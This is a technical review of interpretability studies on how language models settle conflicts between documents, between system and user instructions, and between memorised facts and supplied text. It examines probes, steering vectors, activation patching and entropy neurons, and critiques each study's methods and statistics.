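When documents conflict, a model can choose one answer or report the disagreement, an option it doesn't have in the operator task. Assefa and Cho (2026) studied both choices in *Hidden Commitment*, mainly using Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small 24-layer model. Each prompt contained a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one case, one document dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985.

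To find where the model represents its choice of source, they averaged the residual stream separately for answers that followed the first document and answers that followed the second. They then projected new residual-stream vectors onto the direction between the two averages to score which document the model followed. On held-out questions, the score at layer 13 separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99. Swapping the documents barely changed this separation, and the score tracked the position of the document the model used, whether or not that document was truthful.

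The near-perfect score is less surprising because Assefa and Cho took this reading at the tokens of the answer itself, when the model is already writing "1922" or "1985". Readings at the end of the prompt were much weaker. The answer's wording alone wouldn't reveal its position in the prompt, so the direction does carry information about the source, but the model may have chosen its answer before the reading.

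Steering is better evidence that the direction matters. Assefa and Cho added the direction to the residual stream at the last 32 prompt tokens and around the start of the answer, for 100 questions with the documents in both orders. Without steering, 51.5% of answers followed the second document. Among answers that clearly followed one document, steering towards the second raised this share to 74.7%, and steering towards the first lowered it to 32.2%. Of the answers that switched sides, 41 of 42 moved in the intended direction when steered towards the second document, and 35 of 36 did when steered towards the first. A random direction left the rate between 51.0% and 52.3%. Steering therefore shifted probability between the competing answers predictably, although about four in five answers stayed the same. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where the source changed in 28 of 960 runs,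 compared with 2 for a random direction.

### Choosing a side and disclosing the conflict

With an ordinary question-answering prompt, only 10.9% of Qwen's answers acknowledged the disagreement. When Assefa and Cho asked the model to describe any conflict, 35.3% of its answers did so, and 22.4% did so without choosing a side. Another language model labelled the answers, with some manual checks.

The researchers found a separate direction for disclosure at layer 17, just before the response begins. It distinguished answers that disclosed the conflict from plain answers with an AUC of 0.77, or 0.86 if they counted only answers that took no side. They tested steering on 109 prompts where the model had ignored the request to describe the conflict and couldn't answer the question from memory. Adding the direction produced an acknowledgement in up to 29 cases. Also adding a direction at layer 23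 that discourages one-sided answers raised this to 46, but 56 answers remained one-sided. In one successful case, the unsteered model said that the first Pokémon game came out in 1989. With steering, it reported that one document gave 1996 and the other 1989, and that the context couldn't settle the question.

To choose a source, the model puts one date or the other in the same place in a sentence. Disclosing the conflict changes the response from its first words, which may be why the disclosure signal appears before the response and why steering it is harder. Assefa and Cho conclude that the two are separate internal states. The different positions and layers support this, but disclosure labels are noisier than source labels, which would lower the AUC even if the internal signal were equally clear. A more direct test would steer the choice of source and check that the disclosure rate stays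 the same, then steer disclosure and check that the choice of source does. Another useful test would steer towards disclosure when the documents agree. If the model then reported a conflict that didn't exist, the vector would be adding a stock phrase instead of making the model report a conflict it had detected.

A model can represent a conflict between documents even when it gives a confident, one-sided answer. Assefa and Cho identified a small set of MLP neurons that write into the source direction. The signal from these neurons was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they agreed or when there was only one, even on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. The model's answers seldom mention the disagreement. If "1989" has a probability of 0.95 at the position of the date, next-token entropy is low whether the other document agreed, disagreed or was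 absent.

### System instructions against user instructions

Chat models receive the developer's instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Control Illusion*. The models often failed to apply this priority, even in simple formatting conflicts, and rarely mentioned the conflict.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) extended these prompts to study the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five. For comparison, other prompts put both instructions in the user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a majority and a minority of professionals. Zeng trained linear probes at the last prompt token to predict whether the response would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the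 other one or neither. The probes' performance rose steeply until about layer 10, and their AUC exceeded 0.89 in every setting.

An AUC of 0.89 may be less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled three outcomes that were not equally common. If 85% of responses followed the user, 10% the system and 5% neither, a classifier that ignored the activations and always output these three frequencies would have a pooled AUC of 0.90. The rise in AUC up to layer 10 is therefore more informative than the value it reaches.

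Zeng also used logit attribution to measure how much the tokens of each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the logit of the first output token. When the two contributions had opposite signs, Zeng counted this as the model detecting a conflict. This happened in 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of prompts that set a majority against a minority. Zeng counted the system as the winner in 10.9% of detected conflicts, and the majority in 71.7%. (The paper's caption describes these last two figures as shares of all prompts, which can't be right, since 71.7% is more than the 16.4% in which any conflict was detected.)

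The calculation behind these wins has a flaw. Zeng divides each contribution by the sum of the two:

S(system) = C(system) / (C(system) + C(user))

If C(system) is −3 and C(user) is +1, the sum is −2 and the system's share is +1.5, so the system is counted as the winner even though its tokens contributed negatively to the predicted token. The result is reliable only when the sum is positive. The first token may also fit both instructions, since long and short answers can both begin with "The".

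To build a steering vector, Zeng subtracted the average layer-12 activation on system–user prompts from the average on majority–minority prompts, hoping to transfer the stronger obedience to the system. But on a question about the capital of China, stronger steering shortened the answer whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. In another test, where the system allowed at most one use of the word "like" and the user wanted at least ten, the steered model got stuck in a loop and wrote it 339 times. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. Random vectors sometimes shortened answers too, and strong steering destroyed the grammar, so general disruption is at least as plausible an explanation.

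### A probe that predicts well and steers badly

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, added several controls that Zeng's study lacked. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions whose results a program can check, such as JSON (a data format) against plain text, and assigned each instruction to the system and to the user in turn. They also put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system role itself. Given only one instruction, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of trials. It followed a plainly worded system instruction 29 percentage points less often than in the control with both instructions in the user's message, so the system role made the model less likely to follow an instruction. In Gemma-4-31B,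 the system role raised the rate by 45 points.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also trained probes to predict which instruction would win. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two outcomes so that guessing gives 0.5. The best probe reached 0.97 in Llama. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict, the style of wording and each instruction's role reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 points to what could be predicted from the prompt's design. The simplest probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, peaked at 0.81, barely better than that classifier. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction performed at chance on average when tested on another, so at least in that model, they hadn't found a general signal that the system instruction would win.

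The steering experiments covered four conflicts in Llama. The researchers trained one probe per conflict at layer 12 and averaged the probes' directions. Adding the average direction raised compliance with the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. They counted only intact text, because one discarded setting had an apparent compliance rate of 27.6% even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four conflicts raised compliance to only 15.6%, so, as in the belief-action experiment, a direction that predicted the outcome well did not control it.

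In some conflicts, the gain also depended on which instruction came from the system. When the system asked for plain text and the user for JSON, steering brought compliance to 85%, but when the instructions were swapped, it stayed near zero. A vector that simply favours plain text would produce this result without changing whom the model obeys. The conflict between past and present tense showed the same asymmetry. The evidence that steering changes whom the model obeys is better for the conflicts over list style and opening word, where it worked in both directions. Even there, one reply began with "Hello" as instructed but continued with "I can't engage in conversation" and became much shorter.

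### Where each study locates the resolution

| Study | Model (layers) | Method and criterion | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J (28) | Logit lens: accuracy gap reaches half its final size | 13–14 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models | Probes: both rules become detectable | About 5–20 |
| Jiao and colleagues | The same four | Logit lens: rule names gain probability | Late layers |
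| Assefa and Cho | Qwen3.5-0.8B (24) | Logit lens: a margin between the answers appears | 4.5 (median) |
| Assefa and Cho | Qwen3.5-0.8B (24) | Source direction: best readout, also used for steering | 13 |
| Zeng | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Probes: steep rise ends | About 10 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Three kinds of probe: highest accuracy | 14, 20 and 26 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Steering with the average direction | 12 |

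The differences can't all come from the type of conflict, because the layer varies just as much within a single study. Three probes trained on the same Llama activations peak at layers 14, 20 and 26. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the logit lens shows a preference between the two answers about eight layers before the source direction is most readable. Assefa and Cho infer that this direction reflects a preference that already exists. However, they measured the preference on only 30 questions, the logit lens is often unreliable so early in a network, and the margin between the answers may partly reflect a fixed bias towards one of the two tokens.

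The steering results also don't show at which layer the model decides. If adding a vector at layer 12 changes the model's answer, later layers can still act on the difference, but the model may form its preference before layer 12 or well after it.

Activation patching could narrow this down. It suits prompts with two documents because swapping the documents gives two runs with nearly identical text. Assefa and Cho tried it on 14 pairs and found that copying the output of one attention head in layer 11 restored about 65% of the signal from the MLP neurons at that layer. This suggests that attention carries information about the source into the middle layers, but the test measured an internal signal, not the answer. The patching experiments on multiple-choice questions tracked the answer itself.

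## Remembered facts against supplied text

When one competing answer comes from training and the other from the prompt, experimenters control only the one in the prompt. They can put any claim there, but they have to query the model to find out which answer it learned in training.

In the standard experiment, researchers first ask the model a question without supporting text and keep the question if the model gives the expected answer. They then add a text that states a different answer and ask again. They use the logit lens to track the logits or probabilities of the two answer tokens across layers at the last position of the prompt.

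### Apple, Google and GPT-2

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether a model follows a remembered fact or a conflicting statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Apple" if it follows the remembered fact and "Google" if it follows the prompt. The researchers ran 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 small (12 layers) and a similar set on Pythia 6.9B (32 layers).

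GPT-2 repeated the false answer 96% of the time. The logits of both answers rose through the network, from below 1 to around 15, and the false answer's logit began to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer. In the average curves, the true answer (e.g. "Apple") never had a clearly higher logit than the false one (e.g. "Google").

Ortu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to see which components favoured each answer. Attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the MLPs did. Two attention heads in the last two layers did the most to reduce that lead. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, rather than looking up "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

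Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main results but found problems with the prompts, which were meant to include only facts that the model could recall. Without the false statement, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in almost half of them the false statement may not have been competing with a firmly remembered fact.

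Many prompts also contained the true answer. More than half of all prompts were about cars or computers, and nearly all of these asked which company made a product. The product's name often began with the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so a high logit for "Microsoft" could come from copying rather than memory. After the researchers boosted the two heads, the true answer won more often than the false one in only three subject categories, including cars and computers.

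The format of the prompt mattered as much as the heads did. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), and the share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%, though on a somewhat different set of facts. They then boosted the two heads on the question prompts as well:

| GPT-2's top token | Question format | Question format, heads boosted |
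|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer | 2,171 | 175 |
| Anything else | 0 | 1,403 |

The zero is there because the researchers had removed prompts on which GPT-2 gave any other answer. They report 94% true answers after boosting, but that figure leaves out the last row. Over all 4,329 prompts, the share is 64%. Boosting the heads eliminated 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones, so it blocks copying well and restores the fact much less well. Anyone who checked only whether the false answer was gone would count all 1,996 as recalled facts.

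In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, intervening on the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens showed almost nothing for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each final logit appeared in the last layer. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether Llama lacks such specialised heads or the lens fails to detect them.

Wording still matters in much larger models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five such models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. When a false statement came before the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time. When the statement came after Claude had given its own answer, the rate was 85.1%. Telling the five models to use their own knowledge lowered their rates to between 6% and 71%. A layer-by-layer result from one prompt format may therefore not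 hold for another.

### A correct answer that leads and then loses

In the iPhone prompts, the text is wrong. Systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt often have the opposite problem, where the document is right but the model answers from an outdated or mistaken memory. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) gives the example of a model that dates the start of the right-to-buy housing scheme to 1979, although the document in its prompt gives 1980.

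To find where such answers go wrong, Ma and colleagues used the logit lens to rank the correct answer at every layer in 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In 282 cases (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. It lost its lead before the last layer in 154 of these cases and at the last layer in the other 128. They call this "parametric suppression" and propose that attention brings in the document's answer and that MLPs in later layers overwrite it with a remembered one.

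The count is hard to interpret because the paper reports no control for comparison. In a model with about 30 layers, a token has many chances to rank first at some layer. If other dates in the same document also rank first and then drop in half the cases, the correct answer's temporary lead means little.

The 128 cases at the last layer need particular care. Ma and colleagues describe multiplying each layer's vector by the unembedding but don't mention the final normalisation, whose learned weights can change how the tokens rank. If they left that step out, some of the late reversals may come from a mismatch between the lens and the model's real output.

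The main example doesn't clearly involve memory. The question asks how many episodes are in season 5 of a television series. The answer "111" leads in the middle layers, but the model outputs "5", which it could have copied from the question.

CoRect is also the name of their method for correcting such errors. It runs the model with and without the document and selects a target token that the document makes more probable and that the last layer attends to in the text. It then looks for MLPs that lower the target's logit and adds a correction to each:

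φₗ = −(uₗ · w / ‖w‖²) w, if uₗ · w < 0

Here uₗ is the MLP's output at layer ℓ and w is the target's row of the unembedding. The correction cancels the part of the output that lowers the target's logit. If we ignore normalisation and effects on later layers, this must raise the logit, whatever caused the MLP to lower it. A better answer therefore shows that the method chose a good target, but not that the MLP had supplied a competing memory.

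On Natural Questions, accuracy rose in all four models tested, for example from 68.7% to 71.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 46.3% to 56.3% in Mistral 7B. The net gains equal 8% to 19% of each model's errors. The correct answer had led temporarily in 56% of the 500 cases. Those cases were specially selected, so the two shares needn't match, but the gap suggests that an answer that led temporarily is often not easy to recover.

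NQ-Swap replaces the answer in each document with another name, so that the document contradicts what the model learned in training. On this test, CoRect raised Llama 3's agreement with the document from 60.7% to 79.3%. Context-aware decoding, a simpler method that adjusts only the final output probabilities, reached 80.1%, although CoRect was ahead by 1 to 5 points in the other three models. If a correction at the output can work this well, CoRect's success is weak evidence that the conflict takes place in the MLPs it modifies.

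### Two conflicting facts learned in training

*Where Knowledge Collides* controls what the model remembers by teaching it both answers. The researchers built SynWikiBio, a set of biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changes the person's university or employer. For instance, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Each invented name begins with a different token, so the first token identifies the answer. The researchers further trained four existing models on these biographies, and trained "clean" versions on a set without the contradictions.

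To find the parts of the model responsible for each fact, they applied the logit lens three times per layer: before the attention module, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP. A sub-layer's credit for a token t is the change in its probability:

credit(attention) = P(t after attention) − P(t before attention)

credit(MLP) = P(t after MLP) − P(t after attention)

They did this for the two universities or employers and, as a control, for the five most probable other tokens. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, layers 21 to 47 received most of the credit, and attention received more than the MLPs.

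Crediting each layer by how much it changes an answer's probability favours late layers. Adding 1 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.00027 or from 0.50 to 0.73. The second increase is over a thousand times larger, although the logit changes by the same amount. Early layers therefore get almost no credit, because both answers are still improbable there. Changes in the logit difference between the two answers would give a fairer comparison.

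The interventions don't depend on this scale. The researchers took prompts on which a model gave the second fact, and replaced some of its attention outputs with those of the clean model, which had learned only the first. They also tried this with DynamicQA, a set of real facts that includes changing and disputed ones, after training the models on contradictory versions of them. These are the shares of answers that switched to the first fact:

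| Model | Best single layer, invented facts | Best single layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented facts | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best single layer was always among the last few. However, the clean model's late attention output may already contain the token "Uk", in which case the patch just inserts the answer, as the patches from the Mars prompt did. Ablation avoids this problem because it adds nothing. The 30 heads that most supported the second fact did help it win, because when they were zeroed, the first fact replaced it in 43% to 65% of the invented cases and 33% to 52% of the real ones.

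Many of the heads supported both facts. After the researchers excluded heads with a high score for both, 7 to 14 remained on average for the invented facts. Zeroing these changed Llama's answer in 84% of cases, compared with 43% for the original 30. With real facts, the selection left 5 to 11 heads, and in every model zeroing them worked less well than zeroing all 30.

The researchers also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general. Patching the heads that ranked highly in at least half of the cases switched at most 52% of answers for invented facts and 29% for real ones. The researchers suggest that separate groups of heads retrieve the two facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. If so, the other fact may never have been the model's leading answer, and no component need have overridden it.

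### The same head can favour either source

Some earlier research divided heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", which promote either the remembered answer or the one in the text. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this division on questions about capital cities, using the 26-layer model Gemma 2B. The prompt contradicted the true answer either in a single sentence or in a whole paragraph of coherent false evidence. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of each answer. These four heads had the largest effect in the single-sentence prompts:

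| Head removed | Answer in text, false sentence | Answer in text, false paragraph | Remembered answer, false sentence | Remembered answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

With a single false sentence, removing any of the four helps the answer in the text. With a paragraph, removing either of the last two helps the remembered answer. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", which is confusing, since a head whose removal helps the text's answer was presumably working against it. The reversal is the same under either name.)

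The reversal could occur without any head changing what it does. The GPT-2 heads that attend to "Google" and lower its logit might also lower the logit of a true answer if GPT-2 were about to copy that instead. The input would determine whether this helps the remembered fact or the supplied text.

Removing whole modules also had inconsistent effects. Li and colleagues removed each module and tested the model on prompts with no conflict, a false sentence or a false paragraph. Removal made the remembered answer more probable in all three cases for only six of the 26 attention modules and one MLP.

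Interventions on several heads can also work against each other. With paragraphs of false evidence, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing any one of them alone had raised it. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) suggests from these results that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

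Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), stores the outputs of selected heads during a normal run and adds scaled copies of them during a second run. When a false paragraph contradicted a fact Gemma remembered, JuICE raised average accuracy from 0.2% to 73.4%, while a version that runs only once reached 52.7%. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only four examples, all about capitals, but the same heads also worked on topics such as athletes' sports and books' authors. Accuracy without conflicting text hardly changed (78.1% before and 79.1% after), so the intervention did not simply disrupt the model.

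### Predicting the winner from the residual stream

The residual stream can show a conflict between remembered and supplied answers even if individual heads don't consistently promote one or the other. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama 3 8B documents that either supported or contradicted its remembered answers. They trained linear probes at the last prompt token to distinguish the two kinds of document. Probe accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from around layer 8 and reached about 90% at layer 14.

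Another set of probes, applied only to conflicts, predicted whether the model would give the document's answer or its own, and worked best around layers 16 and 17. When the model went on to use the document, the residual stream values from layers 20 to 30 were also more uneven, with a few large values and many small ones.

The first probe may partly detect documents that don't make sense. NQ-Swap, the question set used in the main experiment, replaces a name but leaves the surrounding text, which may still describe the original person. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why models in one earlier study kept their own answer about 47% of the time with swapped names, while models in another followed fluent false evidence about 96% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B with ConflictQA, which contains fluent false evidence, so awkward text is probably not the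 whole explanation. A further control would use equally false documents about facts the model never learned.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then chooses a source. The peaks are only two or three layers apart, which is weak evidence for this order because one distinction may be harder for a probe to learn. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three kinds of probe to predict the same outcome from the same activations, and the probes peaked up to 12 layers apart. The evidence for this order is also purely correlational.

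### From "led at layer 15" to "the model knew and was overruled"

Suppose that the logit lens ranks 1980 first at layer 15 in the right-to-buy example, and the model outputs 1979. It is tempting to say that the model knew the right answer and that its memory overruled it. "Knew" could mean only that the model had found the date in the document, since the date it remembers is 1979. There are also simpler explanations for the early lead, and each has a control:

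| Possible reason for the early lead | Control | Result that would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 is a common token | Ask when several unrelated schemes began | 1980 leads there too |
| 1980 fits the topic | Use a document on housing policy without the date | 1980 still leads |
| The model is copying any date in the text | Make 1980 the date of some other event in the document | 1980 still leads |
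| The lens favours 1980 at that layer | Read the same vector with another lens | The lead disappears |

If 1980 passes these tests, layer 15 probably contains the document's answer to the question. Testing the separate claim that later layers override this answer requires interventions.

The researchers could test this by removing the few components that supposedly override the answer and leaving the rest running. If the claim is right, the model should answer 1980 more often than when they remove the same number of other components at similar depths. Removing every layer after 15 wouldn't test the claim, because the output would then match the logit lens's reading by construction. Halawi and colleagues came close to this test when they switched off GPT-J's late attention heads and recovered almost all of the accuracy seen at layer 16.

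A stricter test would replace the direction for 1980 at layer 15 with the one for 1985, without changing the document, before removing the suspected components. If the model answers 1985, the later layers were using the answer the lens found. If it answers 1980, the date probably reached the output by another route, such as late attention to the document.

Researchers could test whether the model's memory overrules the document by inserting the outputs of the suspected components into a run where the model would otherwise answer 1980. If these components supply the remembered answer, the probability of 1979 should rise. If the probability of 1980 falls but an unrelated token takes its place, the components suppress the document's answer without supplying a remembered one.

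In all of these tests, researchers should count the answers that match neither source. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of how the form of the input affects such conflicts, counts them when it ablates MLPs. Researchers should also repeat the intervention on questions without a conflict, as Li and colleagues did, because removing a component that only overrules the document should leave those answers unchanged.

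## Whether entropy measures conflict inside the model

Studies of competing answers often treat high entropy as a sign of conflict and a later fall as its resolution. *Where Knowledge Collides*, for example, interprets rising entropy in the late layers of GPT2-XL as a sign that two remembered facts are competing. This interpretation is valid only if entropy mainly reflects the balance between the answers. But some neurons in language models raise or lower entropy while leaving the order of the answers almost unchanged.

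### How a neuron can change entropy but not the answer

A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last MLP whose vectors are unusually long but barely affect the logits directly.

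Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but it almost ignores about a dozen directions, since it multiplies anything along them by nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their output still makes the vector longer, and normalisation divides the vector by its standard deviation, which is proportional to its length once the mean is subtracted. If the rest of the vector has length r and the neuron adds a length n at right angles to it, the divisor grows by a factor of

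√(1 + n²/r²)

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, apart from any constant the model adds after the division. If n is 1.73 times r, the logits halve. This flattens the distribution as doubling the temperature would, without reordering the tokens. When the neuron is less active, the distribution sharpens.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the test with the divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, it removed much of the effect on the loss, in some cases nearly all of it. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2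 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation differently in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to adjust. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The model's average entropy was also about 12% lower than before, and it was more overconfident. The three neurons do not account for all of this. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened them, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes added to the overconfidence.

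Direct logit attribution misses entropy neurons because it treats the layer-norm divisor as constant. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that its estimates of attention heads' direct effects were off by about half the size of the true effects.

### Why two logits are not enough

Decision entropy excludes irrelevant tokens, but it can't distinguish a flatter distribution from a stronger competing answer. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens: the competing answers A and B, and an unrelated token C.

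| State | Logit difference A − B | Logit difference A − C | Decision entropy (bits) | Next-token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| All logits halved | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Only B's logit raised | 1 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

In the second row, an entropy neuron has flattened the whole distribution, while in the third, B has become a stronger competitor. Both rows have the same decision entropy and the same logit difference between A and B. Only the comparison with C distinguishes the two cases, because flattening shrinks every logit difference by the same factor. A study of competing answers should therefore also record the logits of a few unrelated tokens.

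A fall in entropy between two layers is ambiguous for the same reason. The logit lens normalises the vector at each layer, so it gives a flat distribution if most of the vector's length lies in directions that the unembedding ignores. If later layers remove the components in those directions, entropy falls even if the answers keep their order. This could well happen in Llama 2, given the late rise in token energy that Wendler and colleagues measured.

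### High entropy with only one plausible answer

Stolfo and colleagues also found that a neuron can raise entropy even when the text has only one obvious continuation. They gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the second copy, the model can predict the next token by copying, and its entropy drops sharply. One entropy neuron becomes more active at that point and counteracts part of the drop. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to another 70%. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy instead.

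The signal seems to come from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first copy.

Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron as a hedge. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model's top token is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 wrongly completed "Mes" with "otherapy" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. The neuron hedges against the risk of copying wrongly, which doesn't require a second answer.

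This matters for research on competing answers because many of the prompts encourage the model to copy. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied answers based on supplied documents. They removed the five strongest induction heads on questions the models had answered correctly. Entropy rose more than when they removed random heads, so on balance these heads make the model more confident. But removing them also reduced the activity of entropy neurons, and ablating entropy neurons lowered entropy. The same heads therefore lower entropy by copying the answer and raise it by activating entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this is why correct answers taken from a document can have high entropy.

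Their method for detecting false answers multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. On questions from the MS MARCO dataset, this raised the AUC for Llama 2 7B from 0.65 to 0.72. The improvement doesn't show that entropy neurons caused the earlier errors, because the induction-head measure alone had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.73 in four tests.

### Token-frequency neurons

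Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which affect a model's confidence by moving its output distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies. The neurons change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When the context gives little information about the next token, a model can rely on how common each token is in general. In Pythia 410M, the output distribution was closer to the overall token frequencies when entropy was higher.

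To identify these neurons, the researchers ablated neurons in the last layer and then restored the part of the logits that follows token frequency. For five selected neurons, restoring it removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. Surprisingly, one of the five brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Pythia apparently predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the true frequencies makes them less probable.

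A shift like this, unlike a pure rescaling of the logits, can change which answer leads. Suppose A is 100 times as common as B. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so a neuron that adds a tenth of each token's log frequency to its logit moves the logit difference by 0.46 in A's favour, whatever the question. If B was ahead by less than 0.46, A now leads. Repeating the experiment with the common and rare words swapped between the two answer roles would reveal the bias.

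### Entropy neurons and the choice of source

If entropy neurons mainly control confidence, ablating them should seldom change whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation*, using prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They ablated the entropy neurons in five models by setting them to their average activations, then classified each answer as coming from memory, the prompt or neither.

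The category changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. This was more than for at least 91 of 100 random sets of neurons in every model, so there is probably a real effect. But Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in choosing the source and suppress copying in favour of memory, and their detailed results give little support for that:

| Model | Remembered to supplied: entropy neurons | Remembered to supplied: random neurons | Neither to supplied: entropy neurons | Neither to supplied: random neurons |
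|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Each percentage is a share of the answers that began in the first-named category. In three of the five models, ablating entropy neurons changed fewer remembered answers into supplied ones than ablating random neurons did. Most of the answers that changed to the supplied one had originally matched neither source.

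The result also depends heavily on the value that replaces each activation. When the researchers used a value three standard deviations above the average (or the highest value observed, if that was lower), the category changed in 99.5% of Llama's prompts. Such extreme values may simply break the output, and the totals don't show whether the new answers matched either source.

### "Feature Rivalry": whether uncertain questions produce opposed features

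Even without entropy neurons, the same entropy can come from different internal states. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) grouped a model's responses by which neurons were active. Responses in different groups often had similar entropy, and entropy often varied within a group. A study therefore has to measure conflict separately to connect it with entropy.

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) looks for conflict inside Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, here 16,384. Each direction, called a feature, ideally represents one concept. Harshavardhan calls two features rivals if their activations have a strong negative correlation across prompts, and proposes that they compete when the model is uncertain.

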